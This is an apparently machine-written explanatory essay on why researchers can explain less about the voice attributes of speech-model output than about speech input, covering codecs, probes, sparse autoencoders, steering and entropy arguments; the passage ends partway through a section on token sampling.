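# Why interpretability of speech output lags behind interpretability of speech input

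## How voice models hear and speak, and what it means to interpret them

A speech-to-speech model takes in a person's speech and answers in speech. Interpretability research tries to explain what such a model does by looking inside it to find which internal numbers carry which information and which of them change the output. So far, researchers can explain a good deal about the speech input side, the part of the model that turns sound into text or internal representations. They can explain much less about the speech output side, which produces the reply. The main gap is in explaining the reply's voice attributes, meaning everything that speech carries besides its words: the speaker's apparent identity, emotion, accent and age, and the prosody (pitch, timing, loudness and rhythm).

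There are several proposed explanations for the gap. Labels for voice attributes are scarce. A sentence can be spoken in many acceptable ways, and models choose among them partly at random. Models produce sound in units that are numeric codes people cannot read, while some standard interpretability tools assume a vocabulary of words. Researchers may also have started studying the output side later and spent less time on it. The gap matters for auditing because someone testing whether a voice model will imitate a real person or manipulate a listener's feelings would want to know more than how the model sounded in a particular test.

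### One question, from microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose someone takes two seconds to ask a voice assistant how deep the ocean is. A microphone turns the question into a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. At the common rate of 16,000 readings a second, the list contains 32,000 numbers.

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to process the waveform. Software converts it into a mel spectrogram, a picture of how much energy lies in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An encoder network then shrinks this picture eightfold along the time axis and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) for each 80 milliseconds of sound, which turns the question into 25 vectors.

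The vectors enter a large language model that the team calls the Thinker. At every layer and position, the Thinker computes another vector, called a hidden state, and most interpretability work analyzes these hidden states. The Thinker writes the answer as text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A second network, the Talker, receives that text as the Thinker produces it, along with the conversation so far and features from the audio. It predicts codec tokens, which are discrete codes for short frames of sound. A small convolutional network turns the codes into a waveform, 80 milliseconds at a time. The team's later *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the same process with a coarser encoder that outputs one vector per 160 milliseconds.

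The encoder's training data is an early sign of the asymmetry. Qwen3-Omni's encoder learned from 20 million hours of audio, about 90 per cent of it for speech recognition (ASR), the task of turning speech into a written transcript. Other models wrote most of those transcripts, so they contain errors, but nearly every clip came with a readable target. A transcript records a clip's words but not its tone.

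### Three designs

Not every system uses Qwen's design. *MOSS-Speech* (OpenMOSS team, 2025) sorts spoken dialogue systems into three designs by how they use text between speech input and speech output.

In the oldest design, the cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech (TTS) system reads the reply aloud. Only text passes between these stages, so emotion, prosody and speaking rate in the user's voice cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. Cascades are still common. In *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the research lab Kyutai, Volhejn (2025) wrote that many voice interfaces were wrappers of this kind around text models.

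A cascade's output is easier to explain because its speech generator depends only on the intermediate text, as the notation in *TiCo* (2026) shows. Let x be the user's speech, p the written instructions to the system, z the intermediate text and y the spoken reply. In general, the speech generator draws y from a distribution q(y | z, x, p), but in a cascade this simplifies to q(y | z). If a cascaded assistant answers a tearful caller in a mournful voice, the caller's sobbing can have affected that voice only through the words that the recogniser wrote down.

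In the second design, the model hears speech directly but still writes text and speaks from it. This is by far the most common design in recent research. *TiCo* surveys 25 spoken dialogue models released between March 2022 and February 2026, and 23 of them use text as an intermediate. Some models finish the text, or a chunk of it, before producing the matching speech. Others alternate text and speech tokens in one sequence or produce both in parallel.

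Moshi, which Kyutai released in July 2024, is the best-documented parallel case. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time, in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step s, a large network of 32 layers takes the user's audio, Moshi's own audio and Moshi's own text up to the previous step and condenses them into one context vector, z_s. From z_s the model draws a text token, which is often padding because words come more slowly than frames. A much smaller network of six layers then draws eight audio tokens one at a time, each from a distribution that depends on z_s and the tokens already drawn in that step. *RetroThinker* (2026), which builds on Moshi, also describes drawing the text token before the eight audio tokens. Interpreting a frame of Moshi's speech therefore involves examining both the large network and the small one that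 produces the audio tokens.

Removing the text stream from Moshi hurts its speech badly, and Volhejn concedes that most of the reasoning seems to happen in that stream. He regards Qwen3-Omni as basically a text model with a built-in TTS system, because the Talker's output never flows back into the Thinker. That seems a little strong, since the Talker also receives features from the audio input, but the difference between the first two designs is certainly small. The Qwen team deliberately made it smaller in Qwen3-Omni, where the Talker receives the reply as plain text and no longer gets the Thinker's hidden states for it. They did this partly so that outside modules such as safety filters can edit the reply before the Talker speaks it. A filter at that point receives the words but no information about the voice.

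The third design uses no text at the moment of speaking. MOSS-Speech, for example, converts its hidden states directly into speech tokens. The aim is a wider expressive range, since laughter and hesitation have no natural spelling. The team reports results comparable to those of text-guided systems, though its model began as a text model, Qwen3-8B, and was then trained on sequences that mix speech with transcripts. Text in training appears to matter a great deal. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) compares Llama-Mimi-8B, which had no text supervision, with the similarly sized SpiritLM, which did. Llama-Mimi-8B scored 0.9 on the first attempt and SpiritLM scored 8.6. The amount of audio does not explain the difference, because a model a tenth of that size, with text supervision and less than a fifth of Llama-Mimi's hours of audio, scored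 9.1.

### Turning sound into tokens

All three designs can use codec tokens, and much of the difficulty in interpreting speech output starts with them. Predicting the waveform directly is possible but works badly. Volhejn trained a 151-million-parameter language model on raw audio samples. Its context window of 2,048 samples covered only 128 milliseconds, less than a word, and its output was babble in a voice that kept changing. Generating ten seconds of audio took half an hour on a data-centre GPU.

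A neural audio codec shortens the sequence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide the codec into an encoder that turns each stretch of waveform into a vector, a quantiser that replaces the vector with an entry from a fixed list, and a decoder that turns the entry back into sound. The list is called the codebook, and each entry is a numbered vector called a codeword. Training moves the codewords to where the vectors of real speech cluster. In the book's worked example, the quantiser compares a vector of 256 values with 1,024 codewords, finds that codeword 3 is nearest, and outputs the symbol 3. The decoder then looks up codeword 3 and uses it in place of the original vector.

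A list of 1,024 entries is too coarse for the variety of human speech, and a list long enough to be accurate would be unmanageable. Residual vector quantisation (RVQ) instead uses several short lists, called codebooks, in succession. The quantiser picks the nearest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it from the input, and quantises the remainder with the second codebook, repeating the process through the remaining codebooks.

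The procedure is easiest to follow with a single number, such as 7.3, in place of a vector. Suppose the first codebook holds 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, the second in the list, so the first token is 2 and the remainder is 2.3. The second codebook holds −2, 0 and 2. The nearest entry is 2, so the second token is 3 and the remainder is 0.3. The third codebook holds −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The nearest entry is 0.5, so the third token is also 3. The code for 7.3 is (2, 3, 3), and the decoder adds 5 + 2 + 0.5 to get 7.5, which is 0.2 too high. In general, with r₀ as the encoder's vector, level i picks the codeword cᵢ nearest to rᵢ₋₁ and passes the remainder rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ − cᵢ to the next level. The reconstruction is the sum of the chosen codewords. Two codebooks of 1,024 entries each can distinguish more than a million vectors while storing only 2,048.

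This saving makes the tokens harder to interpret, because a later token is a correction whose effect depends on what it corrects. Volhejn demonstrates this with small pictures of clothes, where the same second-level code changes two images in different ways.

Mimi, the codec Kyutai built for Moshi, takes audio at 24,000 readings a second and cuts it into 80-millisecond frames, which gives 12.5 frames a second and 1,920 readings per frame. For each frame it outputs eight tokens, each from its own codebook of 2,048 (2^11) entries. A token therefore takes 11 bits and a frame takes 88, so a second of audio takes 100 tokens, or 1,100 bits. Défossez and colleagues note that a second of English speech amounts to three or four text tokens. Moshi's text vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so a text token takes about 15 bits and the same second takes 45 to 60 bits as text. These figures are capacities,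 and they don't show how much of that capacity holds anything a listener would notice. Still, the model has to produce roughly twenty times as many bits to speak a sentence as to write it, and the transcript accounts for only a few of them.

### "Semantic" tokens, "acoustic" tokens and the last stage

Researchers usually sort speech tokens into two kinds. Acoustic tokens come from codecs trained to reconstruct sound faithfully. Semantic tokens come from models that learned to represent speech for tasks such as recognition, and they follow the spoken content more closely. The name "semantic" is misleading. Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues (2025) warn in *Discrete Audio Tokens* that these tokens mostly capture phonetic units, the sounds of words, and typically carry no meaning in the linguist's sense. *TiCo* calls them phonetic tokens. Mousavi and colleagues also find the division too crude,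 because acoustic tokens can hold linguistic content and semantic tokens can be used to generate speech.

Mimi combines the two. Its first codebook learns to imitate WavLM, a speech model with good phonetic representations, and the other seven handle acoustic detail. Kyutai's researchers first tried this within a single residual chain, but audio quality dropped because every later level had to work on what the phonetic level left over. In the final version, the first codebook runs in parallel with a seven-level RVQ, and the decoder receives the sum of both. In an informal demonstration, Volhejn kept a recording's semantic tokens fixed, let a language model fill in the rest, and got the same words in a completely different voice. The two audio clips show that fixing the words can leave the voice undetermined, but they are weak evidence of what each codebook encodes, which is a question for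 probing studies.

The type of token also determines how much work remains after the language model has finished. A codec's own decoder can turn acoustic tokens directly into sound. Phonetic tokens carry little information about the speaker, so a separate network has to supply the identity and style. That network may be a vocoder, which builds a waveform from a compact description of speech, or a flow-matching decoder, which gradually turns random noise into a plausible sound for the given tokens. MOSS-Speech uses a flow-matching decoder. Its tokeniser was trained only on speech recognition and produces one token per frame, or 175 bits a second compared with Mimi's 1,100. In a system like this, the cause of the voice is probably in the decoder rather than the language model.

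The location can even change between two versions of a product. Qwen2.5-Omni rendered its waveform with a diffusion model, a relative of flow matching. For Qwen3-Omni, the team gave the Talker several codebooks to capture more of the voice in the tokens, and reduced the last stage to a light convolutional network.

Developers can set a model's voice in several ways. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a modern TTS system can speak in a person's voice when prompted with perhaps three seconds of their speech. Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker has its own system prompt, which can contain a written description of a voice or an encoded sample to clone. Kyutai set Moshi's voice during training by recording one actor in more than 70 speaking styles and using that voice for the assistant throughout the final stage. After that, the model almost never spoke in another voice.

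### Four tools for looking inside

Most of the evidence on the interpretability of speech input and output comes from four methods. Researchers tested all four mainly on text models, and each method requires something different from the person using it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states or tokens. For example, a researcher might collect hidden states from a thousand happy and a thousand sad recordings and train the probe to tell them apart. High accuracy on new recordings shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that current speech-understanding models retain cues about the manner of speaking but fail to use them. Probes also need labels, so researchers can't train one for a property that nobody has annotated.

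A model's final output layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that layer to hidden states from earlier layers to show which tokens already score highest at that depth. When the tokens are text, one can watch "ocean" rise in the list from layer to layer, but codec tokens appear only as labels such as "entry 1,307 of codebook 5". *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* used the lens and a technique for erasing information from hidden states, and found that the speech models it examined rely on text representations to reach their answers. One of them, Ultravox, was nearly indistinguishable from a cascade built on the same text model, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently.

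It is less certain how far these text-like representations persist through the layers of a speech generator. MOSS-Speech compared the hidden states for spoken sentences with those for their written forms in a 28-layer model. The two grew more alike over roughly the first ten layers, stayed similar through the middle ones, and diverged again in the last few. The measurement covered only five samples, so it is a hint at most. If the pattern holds, interpretability tools that rely on text would work less well in those last layers, where the model prepares its speech output.

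A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a handful of active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, such as "question" or "French". The method requires no labels in advance, but someone has to name the features afterwards, usually by inspecting the examples that activate each one most strongly. For a voice feature, this means listening to the examples.

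In steering, researchers change hidden states or features while the model is generating and compare the output with what it would otherwise have been. If strengthening a supposed "anger" feature makes the voice angrier without changing the words, the feature plausibly has a causal role, which a probe alone cannot establish. Human listeners can judge the difference, or researchers can use a scorer, which is an automatic model that rates speech for a quality such as emotion or similarity to a given speaker.

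### What would count as an explanation

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the ocean in a slow, warm, low voice. Kyutai trained Moshi on one actor's voice, which would explain the timbre if the assistant were Moshi, but not why this reply was warm and the last one brisk. A request for warmth in the prompt would be a better explanation. Often there is no such request, and the warmth may instead come from the caller's tone, the wording of the reply, a habit learned from the training data, or chance in sampling the audio tokens.

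An error in speech recognition is easier to explain than a warm voice in speech output, because the error can be measured against a right answer. If a recogniser writes "notion" for "ocean", a researcher can look for the layer at which the wrong word becomes more probable than the right one. A warm voice has no correct version to compare it with, so the researcher has to explain why it was warm rather than something else, which requires some idea of what else the model might have produced. The researcher should identify a state inside the model that was active during the reply, show that changing it changes the warmth but keeps the words, and use it to predict warmth in replies they have not yet heard. If a second sample from the same probabilities would have sounded brisk, the researcher should explain how often the model sounds warm, because there is no further reason why this particular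 reply did.

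## What published studies can explain on each side

A few studies of speech input come close to that standard. They start with a particular mistake, find the component that causes it and show that changing the component removes the mistake. Studies of speech output are newer, and most start instead by choosing a voice attribute, then show that a change inside the model can produce it.

### Tracing a transcription error

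*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied tools developed for text models to two systems that transcribe speech. The first, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, has a 32-layer encoder that processes the sound and a 32-layer decoder that writes the transcript. The second, Qwen2-Audio, joins the same encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Whisper sometimes gets stuck in a loop. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, the transcript may contain it hundreds of times. Researchers gathered 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to cause loops and used patching, which means replacing what a component computes with what it computed for a different recording, here a clean one. They patched three kinds of component in every decoder layer. Only cross-attention, through which the decoder consults the encoder's output, made a difference. Patching it in layer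 23 stopped the loop in 76 per cent of cases, and patching it in layer 18 stopped the loop in another 13 per cent. Each layer has 20 parallel units called attention heads, and targeting a single head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1 per cent. Because the researchers chose recordings prone to looping, these figures measure how well the repair works on such recordings, not what the head does in ordinary transcription.

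In a second experiment, the team synthesised 700 sentences in which the speaker replaces an expected word with one that sounds similar, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Patching in values computed from white noise recovered the spoken word in 136 of the 153. Patches in the encoder worked for 130 sentences and patches in the decoder for 126, so both worked for at least 120. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder, which researchers had widely assumed to deal only with sound, also carries expectations about meaning. That seems right, but because the overlap is so large, the experiment locates the source of the mistake less precisely than the work on loops does.

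Glazer and colleagues also built an "encoder lens", which skips the encoder's last layers and passes an earlier layer's output to the decoder. When the decoder received output from between about layers 20 and 27, Whisper occasionally produced fluent sentences that started correctly and then diverged from the recording. A recording that begins "Yes, I need repose" came out as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". With Qwen2-Audio, the lens produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. They suspect that the model had memorised it from a dataset of acted emotions. Anyone who can read the transcripts can spot such a pattern, which is a large practical advantage of studying a model that outputs text.

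### Whisper's invented sentences

Whisper also writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking, an error called hallucination. The decoder's hidden states contain the information needed to avoid it. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on 800 clips, half of them noise or other non-speech sounds that Whisper tended to transcribe as words. In layers 10 to 28, the probes separated speech from non-speech perfectly. Another probe distinguished Whisper's flawless transcripts from its worst ones with 93.4 per cent accuracy. They report a sample of 400 transcripts for this probe but describe only 150 good ones and 200 bad ones.

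In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) looked for features by training sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper small and of HuBERT, an encoder that learned from speech without transcripts. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with 50 active at a time. To check whether the features were accidents of one training run, the team trained again from a different random start and counted how many features had a counterpart that fired on the same stretches of audio. They report that more than half did. In HuBERT, this held in the later layers, with 70 per cent matched at layer 10 and 51 per cent at layer 12, but only 7 per cent matched at layer 1.

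Many features corresponded to speech sounds. In the last layer of Whisper small, the features identified the right phoneme in 92 per cent of frames. The test was lenient, because a frame counted as correct if any one of its active features carried the right label. Some features responded to laughter, sighs or whispering. But most properties were spread across many features. Erasing the vowel "A" took 1,152 features and erasing a trait such as accent took about 2,000, whereas tens of features can be enough to erase a concept from a text model. Naming the features was also difficult. An automatic captioning system described a feature that fired on the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking".

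Even so, steering 100 of the features cut the rate at which Whisper detected speech in non-speech clips from 37 to 11 per cent on average, while its word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. Steering three times as hard almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4 per cent, which made the transcripts useless.

In a follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested the repair on about 27,000 non-speech clips. Changing 25 features in the last encoder layer of Whisper small reduced the hallucination rate from 72.63 to 14.11 per cent. For Whisper large-v3, changing ten features at each of two layers reduced it from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent. The rate comes from Whisper's own confidence scores, which determine whether a clip counts as speech,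 so nobody had to read the transcripts to compute it.

The repair also made transcription less accurate, which the headline figures don't show. In large-v3, the word error rate on clean English recordings rose from 2.11 to 3.70 per cent, and the character error rate on one Chinese test set rose from 10.54 to 66.24 per cent. The team thinks the Chinese result was so poor because the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech. Whatever the reason, the features used to suppress hallucinations also affect ordinary transcription. Researchers can explain speech input better than speech output, but they still understand only some of the errors on the input side.

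### How far ahead the input side is

These tools were new to speech recognition too. Glazer and colleagues described them as underexplored there as late as August 2025. The input side's head start comes instead from older work that compares a model's hidden states with known properties of speech. *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (2024) cites a layer-by-layer analysis of this kind that Pasad, Chou and Livescu published in 2021. Pasad's doctoral thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025), applies the approach to 18 speech encoders. For each layer, she measured how closely the hidden states tracked the spectrogram, the identity of speech sounds and words, grammar and meaning. Resetting layers that the analysis had marked as uninformative improved speech recognition when labelled data were scarce. Pasad still writes that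 understanding of these models lags behind their growing number.

Comparable studies of speech output date mostly from 2025 and 2026. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (June 2025) reported that speech attributes are entangled in the codes of neural codecs, even codecs designed to keep them apart. EmoSteer-TTS, a method for steering the emotion of synthetic speech, followed in August. Work with sparse autoencoders came in 2026, starting with a study of accent in codecs, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (March 2026). Two TTS studies appeared in June: *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) and *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues made the CosyVoice3 system laugh by changing its features. By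 October, *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) had examined the networks that turn compressed codes back into sound.

*Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (September 2026) cites at least five other papers that steer TTS systems or train sparse autoencoders on them. This gives only a rough sense of the volume of work, because researchers cite work close to their own and miss papers they haven't read. A fair comparison of speech input and speech output would need the same database, dates and search terms for both. Someone would also have to sort the results by hand, since many papers on "speech models" concern only encoders.

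The dates suggest that the lag depends on the method. Researchers applied layer-by-layer analysis to speech encoders about four years before the 2025 study of codecs. For sparse autoencoders, the two TTS studies came four months after *AudioSAE*, and EmoSteer-TTS appeared in the same month as *Beyond Transcription*.

The gap in what the studies explain is wider. For speech input, Glazer and colleagues identify which attention head keeps Whisper stuck in a loop. For speech output, Koriagin and colleagues can make CosyVoice3 laugh, which shows that certain features can cause laughter but doesn't explain what activates those features when a voice assistant laughs unexpectedly.

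### Emotions that models register and don't report

The comparison so far has mostly been between words in speech input and voice attributes in speech output. This is unfair if voice attributes are also hard to explain in input. Emotion recognition is a way to test this, because it involves a voice attribute of input speech.

In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) played recordings of actors to five models and asked whether each speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Averaged over the five models and two collections of recordings, the models' answers were right 47 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the hidden state from which the model produced its answer was right 75 per cent of the time, on speakers who were not in the probe's training data.

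A second classifier helps locate where the information gets lost. Just before answering, a model gives each of the four emotion words a score, and this classifier was trained on those scores alone. If it is more accurate than the model's own answers, the scores contain information that the model uses badly, for instance because it favours one word regardless of the recording. If the probe on the full hidden state is more accurate still, some information never reached the scores.

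On CREMA-D, a collection of 4,900 clips from 91 speakers, Qwen2-Audio answered correctly 70 per cent of the time. The classifier on its scores reached 90 per cent and the probe on its hidden state 96 per cent, so most of the loss came from the final choice among the four words. Kimi-Audio answered correctly only 40 per cent of the time. The classifier reached 59 per cent and the probe 86 per cent, so more than half of the loss occurred before the scores. Audio-Flamingo-3 lost little at either stage, with 91 per cent for its answers and 95 per cent for the probe, which shows the failure is not inevitable.

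To test whether the models use this information, Peng and Nuchged took pairs of clips in which the same speaker says the same sentence with different emotions, and copied part of the hidden state from one clip to the other. Copying the part that feeds directly into the four scores changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than copying a random part of the same size. Copying other directions from which a probe could read emotion never added more than about 2 points. In most cases, the models held information about the speaker's emotion that had almost no influence on their answers. Peng and Nuchged attribute this to training, which they say rewards a model for producing the right text but puts little pressure on it to connect everything it detects in a voice to the words it writes.

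The recordings are acted, and actors may exaggerate differences that are subtler in conversation. Loudness alone separates some of the emotions in these collections. Equalising loudness changed accuracy by at most 2 points, but other cues may remain. How reliable emotion labels are in general is a separate problem.

A second study appears to disagree about where the information goes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, trained probes for age, gender and emotion on Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and then fell almost to chance. Probes for the speaker's intention improved sharply at the same layer. Yang and colleagues infer that the models discard information about the voice as they process the meaning. They worry that a model that ignores a child's voice will explain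 how to repair a broken lamp just as it would to an adult.

Peng and Nuchged found that emotion was still readable at the end of the same two models. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two teams probed different positions. Yang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the audio positions, whereas Peng and Nuchged used the position where the model is about to answer a question about emotion. The question may cause the model to collect emotional cues from the early layers before they fade. The amount of training data could also matter, since Yang and colleagues used only 100 samples per category. If the first reason is right, what a model retains about a voice depends partly on the question it is given, and an auditor who probes only one position could easily miss that information.

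### Words against voice

The table sets out the evidence by what the speech carries as well as by direction.

| | Speech input | Speech output |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Researchers can trace some errors to particular components and repair them, as Glazer and colleagues did with loops. | Where a model writes text before speaking, text-based tools apply to its choice of words. Models that go straight to speech tokens are harder to study. |
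| **Voice attributes** | Probes can read emotion, accent and gender from hidden states, but the models often make little use of them, as Peng and Nuchged found for emotion. | Researchers can produce some attributes on demand, as Koriagin and colleagues did with laughter. They can rarely explain why a model chose one unprompted. |

Words are easier to explain than voice in both input and output, and on this evidence that difference matters at least as much as the one between input and output. For output, words are easier largely because most speech-to-speech models generate text as an intermediate step. A developer can also check the spoken words by running a speech recogniser on the audio and comparing the transcript with that text.

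Voice attributes are hard to study in both input and output, but output (the lower right-hand cell) is harder. Peng and Nuchged could measure each loss because every clip had an intended emotion and the model answered with a single word. They used these written answers to study how the model processes speech input. An angry-sounding reply that nobody requested has no such right answer to check against, which adds to the difficulty that voice attributes already pose.

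Words and voice are also hard to separate inside a model. In *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a speech encoder preserves both kinds of information but doesn't separate them. They then trained one with labels for speech sounds, speaker, emotion and prosody, and penalised it whenever voice information appeared in the features reserved for words, or the reverse. In the resulting model, a probe identified the speaker only 6.2 per cent of the time from the word features, but nearly always from the voice features. When they swapped the voice features of two recordings, a classifier recognised the new speaker in 98 per cent of cases, and 99.6 per cent of the speech sounds stayed the same. These tests used hidden states, so they don't show that generated speech would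 change as cleanly.

Emotion separated less well. On podcast recordings, a probe for emotion achieved an average recall of 52 per cent from the word features and 67 per cent from the voice features. Some of that overlap probably arises because people choose different words when they are angry. The experiment suggests that entanglement is partly due to missing labels, since without the penalties that depend on those labels, the speaker was still identifiable from the word features 99.8 per cent of the time.

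### Is the output side just less studied?

The rival explanation is that open speech generators arrived later, which could produce the lag even if speech output is no harder to interpret. Researchers can look inside a model only if they have its weights, and open speech encoders came first, with wav2vec 2.0 in 2020, HuBERT in 2021 and Whisper in 2022. Moshi, which generates speech, came out in July 2024. Neural text-to-speech is older than Moshi, so the argument works best for generators built on language models, to which text interpretability tools transfer most easily.

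Researchers seem to have neglected speech output even when they had a suitable model. Qwen2.5-Omni can produce speech as well as process it. Yang and colleagues and, separately, Peng and Nuchged examined its hidden states, but both analyses concerned the audio it receives. Rapid progress once researchers turned to generation also supports this explanation. Georgii Aparin, the first author of *AudioSAE*, also co-wrote the CosyVoice3 study, which found features for speech sounds, laughter and speaker gender and showed that steering them changed the speech. If only time and attention were missing, further studies should soon trace unprompted laughs and changes of tone to their causes, much as Glazer and colleagues traced loops.

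The number of papers published in the 2026 burst isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Steering a voice towards an emotion is a well-defined task with an obvious application, so papers about it could multiply while the reasons for a model's unprompted choices remain unclear. The rival explanation would gain support if a growing number of studies started from an unexpected voice and found its cause.

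Some published evidence already counts against this explanation. *AudioSAE* also tried EnCodec, a neural codec from 2022, but left out the results because the features were not sparse enough. The attempt failed even though the model was open, and outsiders cannot tell unpublished failures from neglect. The paper gives no figures for the attempt, though, and the study of accent in codecs appeared a month later, so the problem may have been the particular set-up. The evidence from emotion recognition is stronger. Speech encoders have been open for years, and researchers have repeatedly probed them for emotion and prosody. Despite this early start, voice attributes are still harder to explain than words, and models built on these encoders leave much of the emotion and prosody information unused.

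A matched experiment would separate the two explanations better than any count of papers. Researchers could take one open model that listens and speaks, train sparse autoencoders of the same size on the states that process a caller's voice and on those that generate the reply, and look for the same attribute, such as anger, in both. If the features were equally stable across training runs and equally easy to steer, neglect of speech output would account for most of the gap. If the output features were much worse after the same effort, the cause would have to lie in how models generate speech.

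## What theory says about many valid renderings and random sampling

If the output features did turn out worse in that experiment, the obvious explanations would be that one text can be spoken in many valid ways and that the model picks among them at random. Both explanations rest more on argument than on experiment, but fairly simple mathematics can show how much each could explain.

### One transcript, many recordings

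Suppose people say "You're leaving" in eight distinguishable ways, all equally common. Someone who has only the text needs three yes-or-no answers to find out which version a speaker used, because 2³ = 8, while someone who has the recording can write down the text from it alone. Conditional entropy is the average amount of information, in bits, that someone still lacks about one thing after learning another. Here, H(speech | text) is 3 bits and H(text | speech) is 0.

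A recording and its transcript contain the same total information in whichever order one learns them, so H(text) + H(speech | text) = H(speech) + H(text | speech). It follows that

H(speech | text) − H(text | speech) = H(speech) − H(text).

Generating speech from text therefore involves more uncertainty than recognising text from speech, and the difference is exactly H(speech) − H(text). The equation applies to speech in discrete form, such as codec tokens. Mumbling and words that sound alike keep H(text | speech) above zero, but it is small compared with H(speech | text), which includes everything a transcript leaves out, from the speaker's identity to the echo of the room.

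Prosody partly follows from the words, so not everything the transcript omits is free choice. In *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured the loudness, duration, pitch and pauses of each word in 585 hours of English audiobooks, then fine-tuned language models to predict these values from the text. The difference between H(prosody) and H(prosody | text) is the information that prosody and text share. They found a good deal of shared information for several of the features, though the text never predicted prosody completely. A follow-up, *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (2025), found that the most useful context was the previous five to eight words and about one word ahead.

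The method tends to overstate how unpredictable prosody is, since a better language model might predict more of it. Each sentence also had only one recording, so Wolf and colleagues had to infer the range of ways to say it from similar sentences. Researchers who study a speech generator have an advantage here, because they can have the model speak the same sentence a thousand times.

A large H(speech | text) is a property of human recordings, though, not of any particular model. A generator that always produced the same audio for the same text would have a conditional entropy of zero, however much human speech varies. The one-to-many mapping from text to speech therefore can't by itself make a model hard to interpret. Its effect on interpretability depends on how engineers handle it.

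### The averaged voice

The simplest way to train a generator is to have it predict one value for each point in the sound and penalise the squared difference from the recording. Suppose half the people who say "You're leaving" mean it as a statement and end at 100 Hz, while the other half mean it as a question and end at 200 Hz. If the model always predicts 100 Hz, its squared error is 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, or 5,000 on average. If it predicts 150 Hz, the error is 2,500 every time. In general, for a prediction c and a recorded value y,

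E[(y − c)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − c)².

The model can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when c equals the mean. Training therefore pushes the prediction toward 150 Hz, an ending that none of the speakers used. Absolute error, another common choice, is smallest at the median. In this example, any prediction from 100 to 200 Hz gives the same average error of 50 Hz, so training doesn't push the model toward either a statement or a question.

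The same thing happens in real spectrograms. In *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech*, Ren, Tan and colleagues (2022) plotted the values that recordings take for individual speech sounds and found several separate peaks. Real recordings scored 0.367 on their measure of spectrogram sharpness, while the output of a model trained on absolute error scored 0.072. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (2021) explains that this blurring makes speech sound duller and less expressive.

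One remedy is to give the model more than the text. In *FastSpeech 2*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2020) measured the duration, pitch and energy of each training recording and supplied them as inputs. When the system speaks, small networks predict these values from the text. The standard deviation of pitch was 54.4 in the recordings, 44.1 in the older Tacotron 2 system and 54.1 in FastSpeech 2. The small networks also learn from squared error, so the averaging problem can return in them. When the team had the pitch network predict the pitch curve directly, the standard deviation fell to 42.3. The 54.1 figure came from splitting the curve into slow and fast components and predicting those.

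FastSpeech 2 is some evidence against the claim that having many valid renderings makes a generator opaque. It learns from the same one-to-many data as any other system, yet a researcher can read the pitch it predicts for each frame, change it and listen to the result. This doesn't explain why the pitch network predicted a high value for a particular word, but the researcher knows which part of the model to examine.

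Latent-variable systems supply the information missing from the text through an unlabeled vector z. During training, z comes to encode whatever helps the generator reproduce the recording. The distribution of speech becomes p(speech | text) = ∫ p(speech | text, z) p(z) dz, so different values of z can give different renderings of the same text. Sigurgeirsson (2025), in *Control Strategies For Expressive Text-To-Speech*, found that vectors learned from reference recordings mix prosody with the original speaker's identity and words, and that drawing new vectors at random was unreliable and made the speech less natural. These vectors are much harder to interpret than FastSpeech 2's pitch values, although both designs solve the same problem.

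### Drawing one rendering at a time

Models that generate speech tokens avoid averaging by predicting probabilities instead of values. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Llasa*, built a particularly plain example by adding 65,536 speech tokens to the vocabulary of a Llama text model. Llasa produces 50 of these tokens per second, and the probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

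P(y₁, …, y_S | text) = ∏ P(y_s | text, y₁, …, y_{s−1}).

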